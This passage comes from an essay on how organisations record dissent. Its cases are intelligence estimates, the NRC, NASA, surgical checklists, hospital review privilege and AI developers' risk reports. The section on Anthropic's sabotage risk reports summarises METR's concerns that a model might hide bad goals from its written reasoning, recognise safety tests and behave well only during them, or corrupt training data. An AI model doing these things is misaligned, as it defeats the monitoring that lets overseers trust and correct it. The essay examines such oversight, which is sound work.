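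Later findings supported the dissenters. The committee concluded that the intelligence did not support the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that the Air Force had described the evidence on drones more accurately than the majority. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of the weapons.

However, no agency printed a dissent from the flat statement that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", which the committee also found overstated. Two CIA analysts told the committee afterwards that "we assess" or "we judge" would have been more accurate. An INR analyst had disagreed with the judgement on drones but had not joined the Air Force's footnote, and suggested that the speed of the process was probably the reason. So the absence of a footnote was weak evidence that everyone agreed. More time might have produced one or two more footnotes, but the committee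 did not think it would have corrected the estimate's fundamental errors. Minority reports can record only doubts that somebody already has, and most of the analysts the committee interviewed still held the same basic views.

### What the public got to read

On 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies approved the classified estimate, the director of central intelligence published a 28-page unclassified paper on the same subject. According to Priest (2004) in the Washington Post, it was the only comprehensive assessment of Iraq's weapons that the public saw before the war. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) points out that it appeared a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force.

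The paper became a summary of the estimate partway through its drafting. The CIA's deputy director had ordered it in May, after a meeting at the White House, and Prados describes a July draft in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. Once work on the estimate was under way, the council's staff decided to declassify the estimate's key judgements and use them in the paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the paper with the estimate.

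| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | "Most agencies" believe Iraq is rebuilding it; INR explains its dissent | "Most analysts" believe it; no dissent |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department and INR dissent by name | "Some" specialists disagree; no names |
| Drone | Air Force dissents and gives its reason | "Most analysts" agree with the judgement; no dissent |
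| Biological programme | "We judge that" it is active and mostly larger than before | The same claim as a fact |
| Chemical stockpile | Estimated size, with a warning of "little specific information" | Estimated size, with no warning |

A reader of the public paper could infer from the word "most" that somebody disagreed, but not that the dissenters on the tubes and the drone were the agencies with the most expertise in those subjects. The paper added that Iraq could use biological weapons against the American homeland. The estimate had discussed such attacks mainly as something Iraq might attempt if its government feared for its survival.

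One of the officers responsible told the committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know whether the paper would carry the agencies' name, and he described the change as purely stylistic. But a similar paper from 1998 had used "we" only once and had still conveyed uncertainty with phrases such as "Iraq probably".

The other explanation was secrecy. The council did not reveal disagreements between agencies in unclassified papers, because a foreign government might learn which cover story American experts would believe. If Iraq knew that some of them thought the tubes were for rockets, it could offer that explanation even if it was false. The concern is serious in principle, and an AI developer could have a similar one about publishing an objection that explains how to defeat a safeguard. But it doesn't justify what happened to the dissent on the tubes. The public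 paper gave away the possible cover story by disclosing that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It didn't tell American readers that those specialists included the government's own nuclear experts.

Members of Congress could read the dissents in the classified estimate before the vote. Outsiders cannot establish what President George W. Bush learned about the dissents from his intelligence briefings. The White House refused to give the committee the relevant daily briefs, so it could not fully determine whether the agencies' judgements had reached policymakers properly.

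Even inside the government, claims sometimes circulated without the objections to them. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 declaration to the United Nations, left out INR's doubts about African uranium. Printing a dissent in the original document doesn't ensure that later documents repeating the claim will include it.

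The public saw the dissents only after the invasion of March 2003. That July the White House released excerpts from the estimate, including the key judgements. The Australian Parliament later reprinted them, underlining every passage missing from the 2002 paper. The National Security Archive (2004) requested the whole estimate under the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2004 the CIA sent 93 pages. Only 14 of them contained text, nearly all of it already public. The Senate committee published its comparison in July 2004, 21 months after Congress had needed it.

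### The 2025 memorandum on Venezuela

In 2025 the public saw a dissent much sooner, and this time the dissenting agency was closer to the White House's position than the majority was. The dispute concerned Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In March President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people his administration accused of belonging to the gang. The act permits the removal of citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so the legal case depended heavily on whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang.

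*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute, reconstructs the events. The National Intelligence Council had concluded in February that the government did not control the gang. On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked the council to "rethink" that conclusion. In April he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. CSIS allows for an innocent reason for the first request, since new interviews with detained migrants had become available. An innocent reason for the second message is harder to find, although Gabbard's office called the press report about the e-mails "false and fabricated".

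The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), dated 7 April, records a partial dissent from the FBI but keeps the council's conclusion. It describes the gang Tren de Aragua as a loose network of small cells and considers it highly unlikely that the gang coordinates migrant smuggling on a large scale. FBI analysts accepted the overall assessment but, based on interviews with detained migrants, believed that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate to the United States and using them as proxies in several countries. Most of the other agencies did not find this information credible because the migrants had an incentive to tell their interviewers something incriminating.

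In half a page, the memorandum explains how analysts weighed the law-enforcement sources. This makes it a fuller record of dissent than a footnote alone, because it includes the majority's answer and shows exactly how narrow the disagreement was. CSIS suggests a non-political reason for the disagreement: agencies tend to overvalue intelligence they collected themselves, and the FBI was closest to the interviews.

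The text became public through a Freedom of Information Act request by Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation. She filed it on 25 April and expected to have to sue, but ODNI sent her the memorandum, with some passages blacked out, after seven business days. ODNI averages 80 days for simple requests, and she could only speculate about why this one went so fast. The released version included the FBI's dissent, so an agency can sometimes publish a disagreement promptly and still protect its sources. But Harper knew what to ask for only because newspapers had already reported leaks about the assessments.

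According to the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), filed in an appeal over the deportations, the government's lawyers relied heavily on the FBI's dissenting assessment of the gang without giving the court the council's memorandum, which stated the majority's view. The ACLU, which was opposing the government in the case, asked the judges to admit the memorandum so that they could read both. In 2002, by contrast, the public had received the majority's view without most of the dissent.

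A week after the memorandum's release, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Klepper (2025), in *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*, reports that her office accused both of opposing Trump but gave no examples. Each had more than 25 years' experience in intelligence. In his *Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC* (2025), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked for evidence of the alleged bias. New administrations often replace senior officials, so the timing alone does not prove that Gabbard dismissed them because of the memorandum. Members of the council serve at the director's pleasure, so the law offered them little protection.

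Collins and Langan-Riekhof had led the body that wrote the majority judgement, from which the FBI dissented. Rules that guarantee space for minority views do not protect a majority whose conclusion displeases the people in charge. An AI developer's management has similar power over its safety group.

The council's work has suffered in another way. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025 amid tensions with Gabbard's office. This left fewer joint reports in which an agency could print a footnote. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and an official told the reporters that the CIA had recently resumed work on some assessments. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that intelligence staff are learning to keep quiet from firings and the loss of security clearances. If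 so, fewer disagreements will reach a drafting meeting.

### Whether footnotes make the main text vaguer

One objection to printed dissent is that it weakens the judgement it accompanies. Suppose five agencies believe that a country has a weapon and a sixth believes only that it might. An officer who wants a united document could offer to write that the country "may be pursuing a capability" if the sixth agency drops its footnote. Every agency can accept that sentence, but a policymaker would learn very little from it. On this view, agencies can bargain with their right to a footnote, and the bargaining produces text too vague to be wrong. The final document would show no trace of a footnote that had been traded away, so readers cannot tell from published estimates how often this happens.

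The Venezuela memorandum may contain an example. It states that Venezuela's leaders "probably sometimes" tolerate the gang's presence in the country, a phrase that CSIS calls extraordinary for an intelligence assessment. Directive 203 gives "probably" a range of percentages, but "sometimes" could mean once or every week, so it is hard to think of an event that would prove the sentence wrong. However, the FBI's printed dissent was about a different question, officials' use of the gang abroad, and the authors may just have had thin evidence about what the leaders tolerated at home. They wrote plainly that the government was not directing the gang's operations in the United States, which was the point that mattered most for the deportations.

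Supporters of footnotes can reply that a printed dissent lets the majority state its view plainly, whereas without one the only way to acknowledge a doubt is to hedge the main text. The 2002 estimate fits this reply better than the objection, because it printed several dissents and its main text was, if anything, too definite. Two documents are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that vagueness may not be the main danger. Once doubters have a sentence of their own, they may stop pressing the majority to change its mind, and the majority may feel free to write as if the doubt did not exist. An Energy Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the estimate had "turned out fair in the end" because the department had got its position on the tubes into the text.

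In the invented case, everyone at the drafting meeting could probably accept a line about "some residual misuse risk". If the safeguards team had a right to print its dissent, it could let the executive's staff call the safeguard adequate, and the team could add the failure rate underneath. The board would then see both statements. If the company later published a shorter version of the risk report, it would have more reason to cut the team's sentence than any other.

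## Red-team reviews and sign-offs

A right to dissent doesn't help much when nearly everybody agrees, as American analysts did in 2002 about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Some organisations therefore assign people to argue the other side. Others ask named reviewers to approve each document, so a reviewer with doubts must either sign or refuse.

Red-team reviews and sign-offs produce different evidence. A red team or devil's advocate attacks a plan because that is the job, and may privately think the plan is fine. A reviewer who files a non-concurrence believes the document is wrong and accepts the trouble that refusing brings. In the invented case, a red-team memo suggesting that criminals might split up their requests would show that the company had thought of the attack. If the safety researcher refused to sign, that would show that the person who ran the tests thought the model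 wasn't ready.

### Israel's official sceptics

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had watched their armies gather but still considered war unlikely. An official inquiry found that Israel's leaders had received only military intelligence's assessment. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post recounts that the inquiry wanted the foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, to produce their own assessments. Military intelligence also set up a Review Department to act as devil's advocate. The department is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

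According to Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), the department's officers criticise the analysts' papers and write their own papers arguing the opposite. They also examine sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Kuperwasser, who used to run the service's research division, stresses that these officers are experienced and that the analysts respect them. The officers' memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the analysts can't hold the memos back.

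The service also lets any analyst who sincerely disagrees with his or her own department's conclusions criticise them in a "different opinion" memo. American analysts have no comparable right in a National Intelligence Estimate.

If an assigned critic objects to every assessment, a minister learns nothing from the existence of any one objection and has only the argument itself to judge. The Review Department still existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. That failure doesn't prove the department useless, because nobody can count the mistakes it has prevented. Michael (2024), in *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book about the unit, still calls this kind of supervision indispensable, though difficult.

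The United States took much longer to adopt the idea. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, proposed a similar mechanism after the 1973 war. Marchio, in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, reports that the proposal produced neither a new office nor a directive, although its lessons helped later efforts. One of those efforts was the Red Cell, which a later director created after the September 11 attacks to challenge conventional views.

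Section 1017 of the intelligence reform law of 2004 requires the director of national intelligence to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct "alternative analysis", which the law equates with red-team analysis. But the agencies have to do so only "as appropriate", so officials can decide which judgements to challenge. The section also doesn't require them to give the red team's paper to everyone who receives the original judgement. A policymaker could therefore read a confident assessment without knowing whether anyone had tried to refute it.

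### Refusing to sign at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can raise sincere objections to a draft through the Non-Concurrence Process and to a position the agency has already established through the Differing Professional Opinion Program, according to an NRC summary of the two.

Suppose an engineer at the NRC is reviewing a draft report that accepts a power plant's repair of a cooling pump, and she thinks the pump would fail in an earthquake. She should first raise the problem informally. If that doesn't settle it, she can file a non-concurrence. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes this process as open to employees whose job is to review and comment on the draft. She writes her reasons on a form, and the managers responsible for the report answer on the same form. They may change the draft, or the official in charge may sign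 it over her objection. The agency must answer her before it issues the report, whereas a diplomat who uses the Dissent Channel may get an answer only after the decision has taken effect.

If the agency has already issued the report, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The head of the responsible office then appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision, and she may suggest candidates for one seat. The panel interviews her, studies the documents and reports to the office head, who decides and explains the decision in writing. She can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. The panel gives her a more independent hearing than a single manager would, but the first decision often belongs to the head of the office whose position she is challenging.

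One released file shows the early steps. On 6 October 2008 an employee named Architzel submitted a nine-page opinion about how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris from a broken pipe could clog the emergency cooling system. The programme's manager accepted it and notified the executive director the same day. Ten days later she sent a 13-page memo to the head of the office responsible for reactors. The NRC (2010) released the file in April 2010 in response to a records request.

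An objector can also ask the agency to publish a completed case, and managers then check whether the file contains anything that must stay secret. This is much more open than the State Department's handling of dissent messages. Architzel's name appears in the index of the released documents, so outsiders can see who disagreed.

Few employees use either route. The NRC's chart of non-concurrences for 2007 to 2019 goes no higher than 25 a year, in an agency with roughly 3,000 to 4,000 staff, and Differing Professional Opinions are rarer. Low numbers could mean that informal discussion resolves most disputes or that people are afraid to file. In a review of its programmes, the NRC collected staff concerns and suggestions and drafted recommendations to deal with the most common complaints. It showed the drafts to people who knew the procedures well, then to senior management, before settling the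 official list. Consulting managers made sense because they have to carry out such changes, but they are also the people whose decisions the objectors dispute.

Both procedures have since come under pressure to become faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes new kinds of reactor, recommended quicker handling of Differing Professional Opinions, with "off-ramps" for resolving them without escalation. It also recommended that the agency match its response to the importance of the safety question. Speed would help an objector whose report is about to take effect, but the other changes could weaken the record. Disputes resolved through an off-ramp might end before anyone has written down the reasons, and matching the response to the safety question would require someone to judge an objection's importance before a panel had examined it.

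### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's formal dissent

A sign-off can also hide an objection. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the joints between each booster's segments and let hot gas escape. They recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

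On a conference call, NASA's booster managers challenged Thiokol's advice not to launch Challenger, and Thiokol asked for a pause to discuss it. During the pause, a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, over the objections of engineers in the same room. One of the four signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

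The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, led by William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know about Thiokol's initial written recommendation against launching or its engineers' continued opposition. The booster managers knew about the recommendation, but they considered the matter settled and told their superiors only about the company's later approval. In the faxed approval, Thiokol acknowledged that the O-rings would be colder than on any earlier flight, but it didn't mention the engineers' objections and presented its reasoning as an "engineering assessment". Anyone who read only that page would have thought that the company's experts agreed.

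Seventeen years later, an objection got even less far. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but the mission's managers didn't pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail calling this decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and seven more astronauts died. Rocha's draft had a name, a date and a reason, but it couldn't influence the decision because nobody who could change the decision had read the draft.

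The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand. A form for dissent isn't enough under those conditions, because an objector with only partial evidence will lose. Rocha and his colleagues wanted the pictures because they couldn't yet show how bad the damage was.

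NASA's management rules for space flight programmes now include a procedure called formal dissent. Team members who disagree with a decision can accept it, support it despite their disagreement, or dissent formally. If they dissent and there is time, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management. The manager there records a decision and sends it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. The project keeps the dissent and its resolution in its files.

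Because the two sides write the document together, the people who favour a launch can't summarise the objection on their own, as they did in the Challenger fax. A project manager may proceed "at risk" before the dispute is resolved but has to inform the next level up. In the invented case, the researcher and the executive would have had to agree on the figure of 9 failures in 40 attempts. The executive could still have released the model, but his superiors would have known that a dissent was pending.

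In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" on launching the shuttle Discovery. They wanted engineers to redesign part of the fuel tank's foam first. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their case and overruled them. The two officials said publicly that they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

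This time the decision-maker and the public both knew who objected and why. The safe landing doesn't prove the two officials wrong, because they had warned of a risk to the shuttle, and one flight is weak evidence of how large that risk was. They were also among the most senior people at the agency, and a junior engineer would have risked more by recording the same answer.

### What a signature proves

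Anyone who relies on a sign-off assumes that the people who signed the form did what it describes. Surgery offers an unusually large test of that assumption. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and discusses how much blood the patient might lose. Completing the checklist is different from approving a risky plan, but both produce a form stating that a check took place.

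*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. Ontario later provided a much larger test when its hospitals adopted checklists under pressure from the provincial government, which made them report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and the three months after each hospital's adoption.

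| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Cases before | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| Cases after | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, a statistically significant change. The fall in Ontario was small enough to be due to chance, with estimated odds of death after adoption 0.91 times the odds before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). That range is consistent with a useful reduction of up to a fifth or a slight increase, but not with a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals.

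The earlier study's design may explain part of the gap. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed to its results, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths, so they had less room to improve.

How hospitals introduced the checklist probably matters too. The eight hospitals had local teams who trained the staff and followed the results. Even there, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34 to 57 per cent. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90 per cent of operations, but they supplied those figures themselves, and the province did not require any particular training. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in a commentary on the Ontario study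 that the most likely reason for the result was that teams had not really used the checklist, since a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part.

The Ontario study can't show how often that happened, because it relied on records of deaths and complications rather than observing the operations. But it gives a reason to distrust any sign-off sheet on which nearly everyone approves nearly everything. Eight signatures on a launch form don't show that anyone checked the test results. The form would be better evidence if each signer had to write down which results they had checked and what finding would have made them refuse. A reviewer could still fill that in carelessly, but a later reader could compare the answers with the results.

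### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AI developers have begun to publish more of their reviewers' reasoning. In October 2025 Anthropic released a report, together with two critical reviews, on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might commit "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, knew of no similar document from another leading developer.

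Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which checks the company's safety claims, wrote the internal review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the other. These reviews combine elements of the two practices described above. The company assigned the reviewers to look for flaws, but they gave their own opinions and were free to agree.

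Both reviews accepted the risk assessment but questioned some of the evidence and arguments for it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, one of the report's authors said the internal team had disputed some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern in the two reviews. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. This let readers see the objections, which is an advantage over a process that continues until everyone can sign the same text.

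The exercise could not have stopped a release, because Opus 4 was already on the market and the company's safety policy did not yet depend on the report (Anthropic, 2025). The reviewers were criticising an explanation of a decision the company had already made. A company can tolerate that more easily than a refusal to sign two days before a launch.

### What METR disputed in the first report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sorts its objections by severity. METR found no "critical" issues, which would probably change the risk report's main conclusion. It listed three "significant" issues, which create real uncertainty about a claim but do not change the conclusion, and nine minor ones.

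The first significant issue concerned the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem, which staff and automated monitors can read. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't carry out a complex plan in secret because it would have to work the plan out in that text. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal without spelling it out, much as a person acts on instinct. Training could have encouraged this if it had penalised the model for revealing such thoughts.

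METR's second objection was that the model might recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. The evidence that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals came largely from such tests, so METR thought Anthropic was too confident in that conclusion. Its third objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train later models. Even a fairly weak model might manage such sabotage if the company had taken no precautions. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

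The review also changed the report. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, 17 minor and six significant. The total later fell to 12, including some new issues.

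Most of that reduction probably means the process worked, since an objection does more good when it leads to a correction than when it is only published. But it also means that readers can learn little from a final report about the mistakes in its drafts. They know about this reduction only because METR described it in an appendix. They can see how many issues disappeared, but not what most of them were or whether Anthropic fixed them or persuaded METR to drop them.

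METR tried to find out what individual employees thought. It asked to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers to a list of technical questions. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR approach other employees privately, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. That answer doesn't cover an employee who thought, like the researcher in the invented case, that the company had followed its rules but misjudged the danger. A reviewer has to ask about that kind of disagreement separately.

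### The reviews of 2026

Later reviews covered models that were already in use or about to be. In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection was that the model might know when it was being tested, a concern METR had also raised about Opus 4. METR read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of the stress-testing team's own review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report while METR was working, so METR published a review of each version and an appendix on how the versions differed.

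Anthropic's risk reports also cover "automated R&D", the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. In May METR (2026) found that the February report's section on this danger did not adequately support its conclusion, a sharper criticism than any in the pilot review. METR again published both an original and an updated review, because Anthropic was planning changes in response.

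The next report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. It raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed two sections of it separately. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

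The dispute over the other section was about how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The August report publicly described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

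The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

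METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic's own best guess was even lower. But like the public paper on Iraq in 2002, it left out a doubt that was in the private text and mattered for a decision.

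METR's correction appeared almost twelve weeks after the report. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

### Whose disagreement the public can see

METR's longer study of the acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published the same day. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa. Readers could see that METR disagreed with the August report but had to take much of METR's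 case on trust.

They learned even less about individuals. Most members of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the team said that a rate of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised it. "Most" is as uninformative here as "most agencies" was in the estimate on Iraq. Brinsa also reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. The public doesn't know who the doubters were in either organisation, or whether they thought the estimates too high or too low.

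Ziegler and Hubinger signed the internal review of the pilot report, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes signed their own. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the acceleration study, wrote on her own website that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. METR had found only that this was plausible. She could say so in her own name because she had not seen the redacted evidence and was not speaking for METR. An Anthropic researcher who had seen that evidence and thought the August wording misleading would not have been free to do the same, and the published reviews provide no way for a single employee to record dissent.

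## Decision logs and confidential reviews: how hospitals divide the record

A hospital employee can record an objection in two places. One is the patient's chart, a dated and signed record of what staff observed, ordered and did, which the patient and the courts can usually obtain. The other is the hospital's confidential review of what went wrong. Staff contribute through incident reports, peer review (in which doctors assess a colleague's work), and morbidity and mortality conferences (regular meetings about deaths and complications). Hospitals want these reviews to be frank, and American law often keeps them out of court.

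### One objection in two files

Suppose a nurse is looking after a man who had a bowel operation that afternoon. At 2:10 a.m. his pulse is 128 and his blood pressure is 88 over 50, and she thinks he is bleeding internally. She phones the surgeon on call and asks him to come in. He orders a litre of fluid and says he will see the patient in the morning. She phones again at 3:00 and gets the same answer. At 6:30 the man's heart stops, and he dies.

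The chart would contain the readings, the times of both calls and the order for fluid. Whether it shows that the nurse disagreed depends on how she words her note. "Surgeon informed" records only a conversation, but "asked surgeon to examine patient, he declined" records an objection and the answer to it. She has reason to choose the milder wording because she will have to work with the surgeon again. A junior doctor in her place might be even more careful if the surgeon also assessed his training.

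The next day she files an incident report. She writes that the surgeon told her to stop ringing, and that nurses on the ward put off calling him at night because he gets angry. This is the most useful thing she could tell the hospital, because it affects other patients, but she probably wouldn't put it in a chart. The surgeons then discuss the death at their monthly conference. The minutes mention a "delay in recognising haemorrhage" but omit that the nurse had recognised the bleeding at once.

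A year later the man's widow sues. Her lawyers obtain the chart, and if it contains only "surgeon informed", they may conclude that nobody on the ward saw the danger. The incident report would correct that impression, but the hospital may be entitled to withhold it. The lawyers can still question the nurse, but she would have to rely on her memory of two phone calls.

This division works well for blood pressure readings, which belong in the chart, and for speculation about a colleague's temper, which belongs in the review. A dissent is harder to place because it can contain both fact and opinion. The nurse's 2:10 request for an examination is part of the patient's care, but her explanation of why it was refused is an opinion about a colleague. If she records both only in the confidential incident report, the chart won't show that she made the request.

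### What the 2005 Act protects

The main federal law on confidential reviews is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Congress passed it after an influential report on medical errors, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US health department. Under the Act, hospitals can choose to send reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses errors and advises its members. In exchange, the law makes the safety information they share privileged and confidential, according to the introduction to the government's final rule, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008).

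The protected material is called "patient safety work product". The definition printed with the U.S. Code's *§ 299b–22* covers reports, memos, analyses and statements that could improve care, if a hospital prepares them for a patient safety organisation and sends them to it. It also covers the organisation's own analyses and anything that reveals deliberations within the hospital's system for collecting such reports.

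The definition excludes the patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, and any other original record. It also excludes information that the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. A hospital therefore can't protect a medical record by sending a copy of it to a patient safety organisation.

Nobody can obtain work product by subpoena or freedom of information request, or use it as evidence in a lawsuit or professional disciplinary hearing. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses work product that identifies the people involved risks a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Criminal cases are an exception, but only after a judge has examined the material privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

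Another exception allows disclosure if every provider identified in the document agrees, and the Act counts individual doctors as providers. In the example, the surgeon could refuse, and the nurse would then not be free to give her own incident report to the widow. The nurse could still describe what she saw and said that night, because those facts exist separately from the report.

The Act also protects people who report in good faith. A hospital may not dismiss a nurse or deny her a promotion for reporting. If it does, she can sue for reinstatement and back pay, and the Act lifts the privilege as far as her suit requires. Employees with other grievances may first have to contest the privilege to get the documents. In *Tinal v Norton Healthcare* (2014), a woman suing over employment discrimination argued that the privilege should not apply to cases like hers, and complained that the hospital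 had refused to give her even a list of the documents it was withholding.

Courts have had the most difficulty with reports that serve two purposes, which arise because many hospitals must also report certain events to their state. Mitchell Williams' *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts have refused to protect records required by state regulations, reasoning that hospitals did not create them solely for the protected system. Courts have recognised limits to this reasoning where state law did not require the report. The Act's definition doesn't contain the word "solely", which may help explain why a legal expert told the inspector general that some courts protect less than Congress intended. State courts have also reached conflicting interpretations, so the nurse filling in a form the morning after a death could hardly predict who would be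 able to read it.

The guide advises hospitals to keep protected material separate from other records and to be ready to explain when and why they created each document. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements* reports that the health department found some providers had misused the protection. Some labeled information as protected when it did not qualify. Others created records to meet outside obligations, destroyed the originals and then refused to hand over the remaining copies, claiming they were protected.

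### Whether protection makes people more candid

The case for privilege is that people will describe their mistakes more fully if nobody can use the description against them. If they wouldn't write the report without that protection, a patient's widow loses nothing when the law withholds it from her, and later patients benefit. The hospital also gets an account of why things happened, which a chart seldom contains.

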